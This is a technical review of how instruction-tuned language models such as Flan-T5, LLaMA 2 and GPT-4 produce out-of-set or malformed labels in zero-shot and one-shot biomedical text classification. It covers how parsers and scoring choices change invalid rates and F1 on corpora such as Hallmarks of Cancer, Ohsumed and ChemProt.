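# Hallucinated labels from instruction-tuned language models in zero-shot clinical text classification

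## How a text generator is used as a classifier, and what a hallucinated label is

Clinical text classification is the sorting of medical documents, such as journal abstracts, discharge summaries or nursing notes, into a fixed list of categories, called the label set. Hospitals and researchers use it to find patients for studies, assign billing codes and organize a literature too large to read. The established method is to train a model for one such task on many labelled examples. With a large language model, the user can instead describe the task in ordinary language, paste in the text and ask for the category. This is appealing in medicine because only experts can label the examples, and they are scarce, as Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024) point out in *Language Models for Text Classification*. But a language model writes its answer as free text, so it may name a category outside the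 label set. Such an answer is a hallucinated label, an error that a model trained in the established way cannot make.

### Fixed outputs and written answers

A conventional classifier often starts from BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and adds a classification layer on top. For five categories, the layer has five outputs, each giving a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the program picks the category with the highest probability. Because the layer has only these five outputs, the program always returns one of the five categories, though not necessarily the right one. It does so even for a text unrelated to all five.

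A text generator outputs tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. T5, a model that Google researchers released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At each step the model gives every token a probability, and the program picks one and feeds it back into the model. *WT5?!* (2020) describes this process as continuing until the program picks a special token that marks the end. The program can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling) or take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding). To classify a text, the model writes out the name of the class instead of scoring class numbers, as the older design does. Even when there are only five classes, the procedure does not restrict the first token to those that can begin a class name.

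*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, gives the example of a model that writes "hamburger" when the only permitted answers are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". The paper counts any such answer as wrong, but reports that its trained models never produced one. *UnifiedSKG* (2022) likewise reports that T5 always wrote one of the two permitted labels when judging whether evidence supported a claim. Both studies fine-tuned the model, adjusting its internal weights on many examples of the task, each ending in a permitted label. With such training, a generator that can write answers outside its label set may almost never do so.

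In zero-shot classification, the user prompts an instruction-tuned model instead of training one for the task. Developers make such a model by further training a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions, each paired with the desired response. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without worked examples. A one-shot or few-shot prompt adds demonstrations, which are texts with their correct labels. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, so the model gets the label set only from the prompt.

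Prompt writers use emphasis to try to keep the model's output to the permitted labels. In *A Zero-shot and Few-shot Study of Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models* (2023), a prompt for sorting cancer abstracts lists every permitted label in the instruction and again under the heading "Constraints", then adds that "Justification and explanations are prohibited." These sentences change the probabilities of the next tokens, probably by a lot, but the model can still generate any token in its vocabulary.

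### How much probability falls on the permitted labels

In an invented example, a model has to sort an abstract into one of the five categories of the Medical Abstracts corpus: neoplasms, digestive system diseases, nervous system diseases, cardiovascular diseases, or general pathological conditions. The abstract is about a trial of chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer, and it mentions in passing that some patients had wound infections. The right answer is "neoplasms", the medical term for abnormal growths, including cancers.

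The probability of a whole written answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt x and the tokens before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Suppose every word is one token. The model gives "digestive" a probability of 0.20 as the first word, "system" 0.90 after that, "diseases" 0.80 after that, and the end marker 0.95. The full label then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.14. Much of the remaining 0.20 at the third word may go to "disorders", which would produce a label that means the same thing but is not on the list.

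Adding up these products over the label set L gives the share of probability that falls on permitted answers:

M(x) = Σ P(ℓ | x), summed over every label ℓ in L

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, call this quantity "probability mass on answer choices". If "neoplasms" has probability 0.45 in the example, "digestive system diseases" has 0.14 and the other three labels total 0.06, then M(x) is 0.65. The remainder, 1 − M(x) = 0.35, is the probability that a sampled answer does not exactly match any of the five label strings.

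Two conditions apply. First, without the end marker, the product is the probability that an answer *begins* with the label, so a label set containing both "digestive system" and "digestive system diseases" would count some answers twice. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore assume that no label is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum at or below one. Second, the program must sample from the model's probabilities unchanged. Greedy decoding gives a single answer per text, which M(x) does not determine. If each of the five labels had a probability of 0.12 and the word "cancer" had 0.40, M(x) would be 0.60, but greedy decoding would write "cancer" every time.

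A low M(x) also does not show whether the model favours a category that is not on the list or only the everyday word for one that is. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that strings with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same limited probability. "Cancer" and "neoplasms" compete in the same way here.

A high M(x) doesn't make the answer right, since all of the probability could be on a wrong label such as "cardiovascular diseases". Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the two separately on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each. Showing models the options without the question raised the average mass on the options from 0 to 67%. Adding the question raised the mass by only about 3 percentage points, but raised accuracy by about 12. A model therefore gets most of what it needs to give a permitted answer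 from the list of options, but relies mostly on the text to choose the correct one. Two of the six models, neither of them instruction-tuned, were most accurate with the prompt that produced the least mass on the options.

### What counts as an invalid output

A written answer becomes a label only when a parser, the program that reads the model's text, matches it to the label set. The simplest parser accepts an answer only if it is identical to a permitted label. A more lenient one also accepts synonyms from a list. Another common parser searches the answer for permitted labels and takes the first one it finds. The table shows how all three parsers handle five possible answers to the colon cancer abstract.

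| Model's answer | What it is | Exact match | Exact match plus synonyms | First label found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "neoplasms" | Correct answer | neoplasms | neoplasms | neoplasms |
| "digestive system diseases" | Permitted but wrong | digestive system diseases | digestive system diseases | digestive system diseases |
| "cancer" | Format error | invalid | neoplasms | invalid |
| "infectious diseases" | Hallucinated label | invalid | invalid | invalid |
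| The prompt's list of categories, copied back | Irrelevant text | invalid | invalid | neoplasms |

A format error is an answer that expresses a permitted label in a form the parser does not recognise. Invalid output is anything the parser cannot match to a permitted label: hallucinated labels, format errors, irrelevant text and missing answers. The invalid rate is the number of invalid outputs divided by the total number of outputs.

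On these five answers, the exact-match parser gives an invalid rate of 60% and the other two parsers each give 40%, though all three read the same model output. The two looser parsers also score two answers as correct, where exact matching scores one. The synonym list gets its second correct answer by matching the model's wording to a label with the same meaning. The search gets its second by picking "neoplasms" out of a copied list because it came first, and it would do the same for an abstract about stroke.

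Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, divide outputs into three groups, which they devised to measure what demonstrations contribute:

- *Out-of-space* answers fall outside the set of permitted categories, like "neutral" when the only choices are positive and negative. Hallucinated labels belong here. So, presumably, do irrelevant text and missing answers, for which the scheme has no separate place.
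- *In-space-out-of-format* answers mean a permitted label but do not match any pattern in the parser. These are the format errors.
- *In-space-in-format* answers are those the parser can read, whether right or wrong. Only these can score.

The parser determines which answers fall in the second group and which in the third. In a task where the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, Long and colleagues' script accepts "not entail" but rejects "no-entailment". They also note that some earlier studies looked for a label only at the start of the answer, so a correct label later in the answer did not count.

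Telling a format error from a hallucinated label takes a different kind of judgement. Of the five categories, "cancer" can hardly mean anything but neoplasms. For the same abstract, "bowel disease" could mean digestive system diseases or nothing on the list. A hallucinated label need not be false. "Infectious diseases" is a fair description of an abstract about pneumonia, but it is useless in a database that permits only the five categories.

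Published studies do not always define these terms in the same way, so a percentage of "hallucinated" outputs needs to be reported with its definition. Edwards and Camacho-Collados check whether the output matches a label and report a single rate of "wrong" or "missing" labels, which combines format errors with hallucinated labels. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, call an output "inconsistent" when it answers the prompt in a different format, and "hallucinated" when it does not address the prompt at all, for instance by repeating it. The copied list in the table is a hallucination by that definition, but "infectious diseases" probably is not, because it does address the prompt.

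### The Medical Abstracts and Hallmarks of Cancer corpora

Schopf, Braun and Matthes (2022), in *Evaluating Unsupervised Text Classification*, made the Medical Abstracts corpus from a collection of 28,880 abstracts on the data-sharing site Kaggle. About half of the abstracts were labelled, each with one of five numbers. Schopf and colleagues kept the labelled half, gave the numbers descriptive names and split the abstracts into 11,550 for training and 2,888 for testing. A generator therefore has to reproduce exactly a name that was added after the abstracts had been sorted into classes, whereas a conventional classifier would do equally well with the numbers.

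The 14,438 abstracts are divided unevenly among the five classes. General pathological conditions is the largest, with 4,805 abstracts, a third of the total, followed by neoplasms with 3,163, cardiovascular diseases with 3,051, nervous system diseases with 1,925 and digestive system diseases with 1,494. The largest class is also the vaguest. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering states such as fever, fatigue and diffuse inflammation, and as overlapping with the four specific classes. The classifier tested in that paper can only choose one of the five labels, but a model that generates free text may give an abstract on sepsis a more specific label than "general pathological conditions".

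The form of the answer is harder to specify for the Hallmarks of Cancer corpus, because each abstract can have any number of its ten labels, including none. The labels are properties that enable cancer to grow and spread, such as resisting cell death, inducing angiogenesis (the growth of new blood vessels) and avoiding immune destruction. Baker, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Cancer Hallmark Text Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe 1,852 abstracts. The most common label, sustaining proliferative signaling, applies to 462 of them, and the rarest, cellular energetics, to 105. Their conventional set-up trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each hallmark, so an abstract with no hallmark gets ten noes.

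A text generator has to put all of that into one written answer. Ten labels make 1,024 possible combinations, or more if order counts, and M(x) has to run over every acceptable one. An answer can be half valid, with one permitted hallmark and one invented. *A Zero-shot and Few-shot Study of Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models* includes "none" among the permitted labels in its prompt because the model needs a way to write the empty combination. The label names can also vary. Baker and colleagues write "Genome instability & mutation" where they explain the hallmarks and "Genomic instability and mutation" where they count them. The prompt uses the second form, and an exact-match parser built on it would reject the first.

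Studies also differ in the labels they use and in whether they classify abstracts or sentences. *Cancer Hallmarks Analytics Tool (CHAT)* extended the ten hallmarks to a two-level scheme of 37 classes and added sentence-level annotation, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Hallmarks of Cancer* describes that fuller version. *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2019) uses 1,580 abstracts with the ten hallmarks and scores each abstract as a whole, as Chen and colleagues do. Edwards and Camacho-Collados classify single sentences, which average 22 tokens, with 3,624 in the test set. A sentence gives a model far less information than an abstract, so an invalid rate measured on one version should not be used for the other.

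### F1 scores and the handling of invalid outputs

The studies mostly report F1, which combines two questions about a class. Precision is the share of the texts given that label that really belong to the class. Recall is the share of the texts in the class that received the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and it comes down to a count of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

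F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes. Weighted F1 weights each score by the number of texts in the class. On the Hallmarks of Cancer test set, the best model of Baker and colleagues has a macro F1 of 81.0% over the ten hallmarks. Weighting the same ten scores by the number of abstracts with each hallmark gives a lower figure, 79.7%, because the most common hallmark has the lowest score.

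The gap can be much wider, and invalid outputs can widen it. Suppose that a test set has 80 abstracts on neoplasms and 20 on digestive system diseases. The model labels 72 of the 80 correctly and calls the other 8 digestive. Of the 20 digestive abstracts it labels 8 correctly, calls 4 neoplasms and answers "infectious diseases" for the remaining 8. Neoplasms then has an F1 of 144/156, or 0.92, and digestive system diseases an F1 of 16/36, or 0.44. Macro F1 is 0.68 and weighted F1 is 0.83. (A scoring program that treated "infectious diseases" as a third class, with an F1 of zero, would bring macro F1 down to 0.46.)

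These figures count the eight invalid outputs as errors, as the T5 team did with "hamburger". Someone who runs a classifier on real records has to handle such outputs differently, usually by dropping the record, giving it a default class or sending it to a person.

| What happens to the 8 invalid outputs | Records left invalid | Correct | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay, as errors | 8 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
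| The program drops the records | 0 of 92 | 80 of 92 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| The program assigns "neoplasms" by default | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| A person labels all 8 correctly | 0 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Dropping the records raises both scores, although the model classifies no more abstracts correctly. It also removes 40% of the digestive class from the data, which would matter for counting patients. Using the default class gives every abstract a permitted label but lowers both scores, because the eight abstracts now also count as false positives for neoplasms. Default rules can be easy to overlook. In one task about which noun a pronoun refers to, the T5 team's scoring rule turned every answer that did not match the candidate noun into "False", so no output could be invalid.

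Sending the records to a person gives the best result in the table but takes the most work. Chen and colleagues note that such outputs may need manual review, and an invalid rate of 8% over the whole Medical Abstracts corpus would mean reading about 1,150 abstracts. In the example of 100, the reviewer would still not see the 12 abstracts to which the model gave a wrong but permitted label, because the parser accepts any permitted label.

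## Flan-T5 and LLaMA on medical abstracts, with no example and with one per label

Edwards and Camacho-Collados made an early measurement of how often prompted language models give invalid outputs, meaning answers other than a permitted label. Their main purpose was to compare small models trained for one task with larger models that only receive a prompt, on 16 text classification datasets. They concluded that the small models could still do better. The datasets include Ohsumed, a collection of medical abstracts, and the sentence version of the Hallmarks of Cancer corpus.

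### Models, prompts and scoring

Flan-T5 is an instruction-tuned version of T5, used here with 780 million weights. LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 are language models Meta released in 2023, used here with 7 billion weights. LLaMA 1 had no instruction tuning and had only learned to continue a text. All three models are very small by 2026 standards, so their invalid rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

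Edwards and Camacho-Collados used three versions of the prompt, each listing the permitted labels, so any model that answered with something else had the correct list in its prompt. They left the generation settings at their defaults. These settings determine whether the program samples tokens or takes the most probable one, and how long an answer can be. Either can change the invalid rate, and the defaults may differ between models.

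The study's parser accepted only exact matches, and its invalid rates count format errors together with hallucinated labels. These rates are therefore upper limits on the rate of hallucinated labels, which could be much lower.

In a second condition, called "one-shot", the prompt also contained one randomly chosen example for each label. Edwards and Camacho-Collados drew the examples three times and averaged the results, but three is a small number for judging how much the results depend on the choice of examples. Having one example per label can also make the prompts long. For Ohsumed, 23 abstracts of about 104 tokens each add some 2,400 tokens, while the ten sentences for Hallmarks of Cancer, at about 22 tokens each, add only about 220.

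### The 23 categories of Ohsumed

The paper wrongly describes the Ohsumed task as "cardiovascular diseases detection". Ohsumed is part of MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of journal articles. According to *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014), Ohsumed holds 348,566 references from 1987 to 1991, with an average of 13 subject headings each. The headings come from MeSH (Medical Subject Headings), a controlled vocabulary arranged in a hierarchy from general to specific.

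Joachims (1997), in *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, turned this collection into a classification task. He took 20,000 abstracts from 1991, half for training and half for testing, and used the 23 broad categories in the "diseases" part of MeSH as labels. An abstract belongs to a category if at least one of its headings falls under that category. Elberrichi, Belaggoun and Taibi (2012), in *Medical Documents Classification Based on the Domain Ontology MeSH*, list all 23 with their sizes in a larger selection from Ohsumed. The largest is "Pathological Conditions, Signs and Symptoms", with 9,611 documents, and the smallest is parasitic diseases, with 427. Cardiovascular diseases has 6,102. Other categories cover the eyes, the skin, the nervous system and diseases of animals.

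The mistake predates the study. *TEXT CATEGORIZATION Corpora*, a download page maintained by Alessandro Moschitti, describes Joachims's task as having "23 cardiovascular diseases categories", and *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020), a review of the field, uses the same phrase. The difference matters for interpreting the invalid rates because telling 23 kinds of heart disease apart would require specialist terms, whereas the real labels are more like the chapter titles of a general medical textbook.

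These chapters overlap. The invented abstract about chemotherapy for colon cancer has one correct label in the Medical Abstracts corpus. In Ohsumed it would belong under both "Neoplasms" and "Digestive System Diseases", because MeSH lists colon cancer under both. If the indexer had also noted the wound infections, the abstract could belong under "Bacterial Infections and Mycoses" too.

This overlap probably limits the scores. Of Joachims's 20,000 abstracts, 13,929 have at least one of the 23 categories, and Cometa's *ohsumed*, an entry in a repository of datasets, gives an average of 1.6631 categories for each. That makes about 23,166 pairs of an abstract and a category, which is exactly the number of documents in the version of Ohsumed that Edwards and Camacho-Collados used. They took it from *Towards a Seamless Integration of Word Senses into Downstream NLP Applications* (2017). This version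 probably lists an abstract once for every category it belongs to, each time with a different "right" answer. If so, a classifier that gives each abstract one label can match only one of the copies, so over the whole collection it can be right at most 13,929 times out of 23,166, or 60%.

Repeated abstracts would cause a scoring program to reject many permitted answers that a doctor would accept, though they would not make an invalid answer valid. They may also help explain why Ohsumed is hard for conventional classifiers, which can only choose labels from the set. In the 2017 paper, a neural classifier trained on words scored about 30 out of 100 on Ohsumed, on the more favourable of two measures, and about 90 on newsgroup posts sorted into six topics.

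Several kinds of plausible answer fall outside the 23 labels. "Infectious diseases" is broader than any of them, since Ohsumed has separate categories for bacterial and fungal infections, viruses and parasites. Other answers could come from a later edition of MeSH. Mouriño García, Pérez-Rodríguez and Anido-Rifón (2016), who built a newer corpus on the same plan, found 26 disease categories in the 2015 edition. One addition is "Wounds and Injuries", so a model that gave this answer would name a real MeSH category that is not an Ohsumed label.

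### Invalid rates with and without examples

The table gives the invalid rates of Flan-T5 and LLaMA 2. The averages cover all 16 datasets.

| Model | Ohsumed, no examples | Hallmarks of Cancer, no examples | Hallmarks of Cancer, one per label | Average, no examples | Average, one per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 19.4% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| LLaMA 2 | 15.4% | 14.1% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 0.6% |

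Without examples, Flan-T5 gave an invalid answer for about one in five Ohsumed abstracts and one in four Hallmarks of Cancer sentences. Flan-T5's rate works out to about 890 invalid answers on the 3,624 test sentences, and LLaMA 2's to about 510. With one example per label, LLaMA 2 would give about 15 invalid answers and Flan-T5 at most one or two.

The examples worked less reliably on Ohsumed. They must have helped LLaMA 2, whose invalid rate averaged 0.6% over 16 datasets. With that average, its rate on any one dataset could be at most about 10%, and its rate on Ohsumed without examples was 15.4%. For other models, the invalid rate on Ohsumed was still as high as 37.5% with one example per label. The prompt's length alone doesn't explain this. The corresponding prompt for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups, has 20 examples of about 285 tokens each, or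 5,700 in total. It is more than twice as long as the Ohsumed prompt, yet the invalid rate on 20 Newsgroups was 1.1%.

LLaMA 1's average invalid rate changed the most, falling from 46.9% with no examples to 3.8% with one example per label. Although LLaMA 1 is not instruction-tuned, this was almost as low as the 3.5% for Flan-T5, which is.

### Instruction tuning, the number of labels and medical content

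Instruction tuning may explain why some models stay within the label set, since it trains them to follow prompts. Consistent with this, Flan-T5 had the lowest average rate of invalid answers without examples, and LLaMA 1 had by far the highest. On the two medical datasets, however, Flan-T5 gave more invalid answers than LLaMA 2.

The two medical datasets were unusual for Flan-T5, which averaged 22% on them and about 5% on the other 14. LLaMA 2's averages differed much less, at 15% and about 9%. Perhaps Flan-T5 learned to copy its answer from a list mainly in tasks like those in its tuning data, and medical indexing was too different from them. The comparison cannot settle this, because the models also differ in size, design and training text. A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after instruction tuning.

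Flan-T5's invalid rate did not consistently rise with the number of labels, although a longer list gives a model more names to confuse or misspell. The rate was higher with the ten hallmarks than with Ohsumed's 23 categories, and on 20 Newsgroups, with 20 classes, it was 0.0% without examples. According to Moschitti's page, some of the newsgroups are very closely related, such as the ones for IBM and Macintosh hardware, but a model can mix up two such groups and still give a permitted answer.

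Medical content alone does not explain the errors, since the invalid rate reached 33.4% on Reuters, a collection of news stories, which is higher than any of the four medical rates without examples. A plain topic does not guarantee a valid label either, since the topic of a Reuters story is often easy to spot. Joachims describes a rather direct correspondence between words and categories in Reuters, where the word "wheat" is a very good predictor of the category "wheat". He found the connection less direct in Ohsumed.

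The label names may be part of the reason. The usual Reuters categories include "earn" and "money-fx", and a model that wrote "earnings" or "foreign exchange" would have classified the story correctly but failed an exact match. Ohsumed has "Hemic and Lymphatic Diseases", where most people would write "blood", and "Stomatognathic Diseases", which concern the mouth and jaw. If label names are the problem, many of the invalid outputs are format errors rather than hallucinated labels. However, newsgroup names such as "misc forsale" are hardly more natural, and Flan-T5 had no trouble with that dataset, which counts against this explanation unless the prompt used plainer names. An experiment could test this by renaming the labels and keeping the texts the same.

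These results do not rule out an effect of instruction tuning, the number of labels or the medical content, because the 16 datasets differ in all of these ways at once, as well as in text length. A single counterexample can show that a long label list is not enough to cause invalid outputs, but not how much a long list contributes to them when the label names are also unfamiliar.

### Fewer invalid outputs and a lower F1

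On Hallmarks of Cancer, the examples nearly eliminated LLaMA 2's invalid outputs, but its classification got worse, with micro F1 falling from 0.249 to 0.168. Micro F1 is the F1 score calculated from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all classes. When every text has one label and every answer is a permitted label, it equals the share of texts classified correctly.

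A rough reconstruction shows what must have happened. Suppose that each sentence has exactly one right label, which simplifies the corpus, and that an invalid answer counts as a miss for the right class but not as a false positive for any other. If a is the share of correct answers and w is the invalid rate, then:

micro F1 = 2a / (2 − w)

Solving for a gives 0.231 without examples and 0.168 with them. For every 1,000 sentences, the answers then divide as follows.

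| LLaMA 2's answers per 1,000 sentences | No examples | One example per label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 231 | 168 |
| Permitted but wrong | 628 | 828 |
| Invalid | 141 | 4 |

The examples removed 137 invalid answers, yet the number of correct answers fell by 63. The permitted but wrong answers increased by 200, the sum of the two. Even if every one of the 137 had become a wrong label, that would not account for the whole increase, so the examples must also have turned some correct answers into wrong ones. (If the scoring program treated invalid answers as an extra class, the number correct without examples would be 249, and the fall would be larger.)

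Among its permitted answers, LLaMA 2 was right about 27% of the time without examples and 17% with them. Under the same assumption of one right label per sentence, choosing at random among the ten hallmarks would be right 10% of the time. The prompt with examples had a lower invalid rate, so someone who checked only that rate would have preferred it.

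## LLaMA 2 and GPT models on cancer abstracts, with outputs checked by hand

An exact-match parser, such as the one Edwards and Camacho-Collados used, cannot distinguish a clumsily worded answer from an invented category. Chen and colleagues had people read the outputs. They compared language models with conventional classifiers on 12 biomedical datasets, and for three of these they also sorted the models' raw answers by type of failure. One of the three is the whole-abstract version of the Hallmarks of Cancer corpus, which has 315 abstracts in its test set.

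### Models, prompts and the manual check

The study covers the June 2023 versions of two closed OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also covers two open models with 13 billion weights each, LLaMA 2 and PMC LLaMA. PMC LLaMA is a LLaMA model trained further on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 medical textbooks. Chen and colleagues tested it only after fine-tuning it on each dataset.

Meta released LLaMA 2 in a base version and an instruction-tuned chat version. The study almost certainly used the chat version, although the paper does not specify this. On the study's code page, *Large language models for biomedical natural language processing*, the name of an output file for another of the 12 datasets contains "llama2_13b_chat". The answers quoted in the paper also begin with phrases like "I'm happy to help!" and "Great question!", which are typical of a chat model. If the study did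 use the chat version, a lack of instruction tuning cannot explain the failures described below.

Each prompt describes the task, the input and the required output, and includes some guidance on the labels. For the cancer abstracts, the required output is one or more of the ten hallmarks, separated by semicolons. A prompt in *HoC dynamic 1 shot test*, a Hugging Face dataset that probably comes from this study, lists all ten hallmarks before specifying this format.

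Chen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero. This amounts to greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot have produced the invalid outputs. In the one-shot condition, the prompt for every test abstract contained the same randomly chosen training abstract with its labels. Edwards and Camacho-Collados used ten examples in their prompts for this corpus.

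The manual check covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, each prompted with no examples and with one. Besides the cancer abstracts, it included ChemProt and MedQA. In ChemProt, the model classifies the relation between a chemical and a protein mentioned in a sentence. MedQA consists of five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. The three test sets total 18,531 items, so the check involved about 111,000 answers, over 90% of them from ChemProt. The main text does not report how many people sorted these answers or how often they agreed.

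### Counts for LLaMA 2 and the GPT models

The table uses the paper's own categories. Roughly, a "hallucinated" response does not address the prompt, and an "inconsistent" one answers it in a different format.

| LLaMA 2's answers | "Hallucinated" | "Inconsistent" |
|---|---|---|
| Hallmarks of Cancer, no example (315 abstracts) | 102 (32%) | 69 (22%) |
| Hallmarks of Cancer, one example (315 abstracts) | 0 | 23 (7%) |
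| ChemProt, no example (16,943 items) | 506 (3%) | 2,376 (14%) |

If no answer falls into both failure categories, LLaMA 2 failed on 171 of the 315 cancer abstracts (54%). With one example in the prompt, the rate fell to 7%. On MedQA without an example, 402 of its 1,273 answers (32%) were inconsistent.

GPT-3.5 gave a small number of inconsistent responses on the cancer abstracts and ChemProt, and GPT-4 gave no problematic responses on either. Both models left a few MedQA questions unanswered. Chen and colleagues found no such failures in the fine-tuned models.

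LLaMA 2 failed on only 17% of the ChemProt items, although the ChemProt labels are codes such as "CPR:9", which look harder to reproduce than the names of the hallmarks. This may be because ChemProt requires a single code, while a cancer abstract can require a list of several labels in a particular format.

### What "hallucinated" and "inconsistent" mean in the paper

The paper's example of a hallucinated response on the cancer abstracts is a request for the user to provide the list of relevant topics. This is irrelevant text in this report's terms because it names no category, so the 32% is not a rate of invented categories.

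The paper defines "inconsistent" in two ways. In the introduction, it means that a model gives different outputs for similar instances, and in the methods, it means that the responses are in different formats. If a model labeled one abstract "resisting cell death" and a nearly identical one "inducing angiogenesis", both in the correct format, its answers would be inconsistent only by the first definition. The counts of inconsistent responses almost certainly use the second, because all the paper's examples of inconsistency concern format.

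The earliest version of the study, *A systematic evaluation of large language models for biomedical natural language processing* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023), put invented labels in a separate category called "artificial" outputs. Its one case came from LitCovid, a collection of articles on COVID-19 with seven permitted topics, including diagnosis, prevention and treatment. When given no example, GPT-4 labelled one article "Telemedicine". The label is strictly a hallucination because it is not one of the seven topics, though it may describe the article well.

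The next table puts the examples from both versions into the terms of the first section.

| Model and task | Answer | Category in the study | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, LitCovid | "Telemedicine" | Artificial (2023) | Hallucinated label |
| GPT model, ChemProt | "SUBSTRATE" instead of the code CPR:9 | Inconsistent | Format error |
| LLaMA 2, MedQA | Discussion of the options, ending with option E | Inconsistent | Format error |
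| LLaMA 2, MedQA | "Pyloric stenosis", with no letter | Inconsistent | Format error if it is one of the options, otherwise a hallucinated label |
| LLaMA 2, Hallmarks of Cancer | Request for the list of topics | Hallucinated | Irrelevant text |
| LLaMA 2, MedQA | Praise for a correct answer that nobody gave | Hallucinated | Irrelevant text |
| LLaMA 2, MedQA | Sentence with a blank where the answer should be | Hallucinated | Missing answer |
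| GPT-3.5, MedQA | Nothing | Missing | Missing answer |
| LLaMA 2, Hallmarks of Cancer | Eight hallmarks as a bulleted list, with an introduction | "Somewhat expected" | Format error for an exact-match parser |

None of the outputs that the paper calls hallucinated is clearly an invented category. The rate of invented categories could also exceed 32%. If LLaMA 2 listed two permitted hallmarks and made up a third, the answer would address the prompt in the right format, so it might not be counted as either kind of error.

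The reviewers seem to have been lenient, since the last row of the table shows that they accepted bullet points when the prompt specified semicolons. An exact-match parser would reject bulleted answers too, so its invalid rate for LLaMA 2 without an example would probably be well above 54%. A human reader who can extract labels from badly formatted answers would count little more than the 32% as invalid.

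The 2023 version also gives counts for samples of 200 answers. On PubMedQA, where the model must answer a research question with yes, no or maybe, GPT-4 without an example gave no answer in 14 cases and added explanations or paraphrased the question in another 32. On ChemProt, GPT-3.5 had trouble with format even with an example in the prompt, giving 94 of its 200 answers in four different forms, such as "A: CPR:9" and "Example-2 A: CPR:9". It seems to have copied the prompt's layout along with the label, so the example may have caused some of these errors.

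### How much accuracy returned with the valid outputs

On the cancer abstracts, the example made LLaMA 2's answers usable and raised its macro F1. The table compares the three models on this corpus and on ChemProt.

| Macro F1 | No example | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallmarks of Cancer, LLaMA 2 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Hallmarks of Cancer, GPT-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Hallmarks of Cancer, GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
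| ChemProt, LLaMA 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| ChemProt, GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| ChemProt, GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Without an example, LLaMA 2 scored 0.58 lower than GPT-4 on the cancer abstracts. With one example, the hallucinated responses disappeared, but LLaMA 2 still scored 0.40 lower, about two-thirds of the original gap. Chen and colleagues extracted the labels from badly formatted answers by hand before scoring them, so format errors do not explain the remaining gap, which came mostly from LLaMA 2 choosing the wrong hallmarks.

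Part of the 0.18 gain must also have come from better choices. Take a single hallmark. Let P be the number of abstracts to which the model gives that label, G the number that really have it, and TP the number in both groups. Then F1 is 2TP / (P + G). Suppose that a hallucinated response counts as giving no label, and that such responses make up the same share h of the abstracts for every hallmark. Leaving them out changes neither TP nor P, and reduces G to (1 − h)G, so:

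F1 without them = 2TP / (P + (1 − h)G) ≤ F1 / (1 − h)

LLaMA 2's macro F1 of 0.1285 and h = 0.32 give a limit of 0.19 for the score on its other 213 answers. With an example, it scored 0.31 on all 315 abstracts. If the 69 inconsistent answers had also scored zero, the limit for the remaining answers would still be only 0.28.

A score of 0.31 is still poor. In the full corpus of 1,852 abstracts, a program that assigned all ten hallmarks to every abstract would have an F1 of 0.40 on the most common hallmark and 0.11 on the rarest. Its macro F1 would fall between these, perhaps not far below LLaMA 2's. With five examples, LLaMA 2's score fell back to 0.18. The manual check did not cover the five-example outputs, so the cause could be invalid outputs, worse choices or both.

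On ChemProt, the example again made LLaMA 2's failures much rarer, but its macro F1 fell by half. The smaller LLaMA 2 model that Edwards and Camacho-Collados tested had shown the same pattern on single sentences from the cancer corpus.

Models that almost always give a permitted label can also score badly. On zero-shot ChemProt, GPT-3.5 had only a few inconsistent responses and LLaMA 2 had thousands, yet their scores were nearly the same. GPT-4 had none, but its macro F1 was 0.33, compared with 0.73 for the best earlier system, a fine-tuned classifier based on BioBERT (a BERT model for biomedical text). After fine-tuning, neither LLaMA 2 nor PMC LLaMA gave any invalid outputs, but on the cancer abstracts LLaMA 2 scored 0.70 and PMC LLaMA only 0.42.

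### Four instruction-tuned models with the labels stated twice

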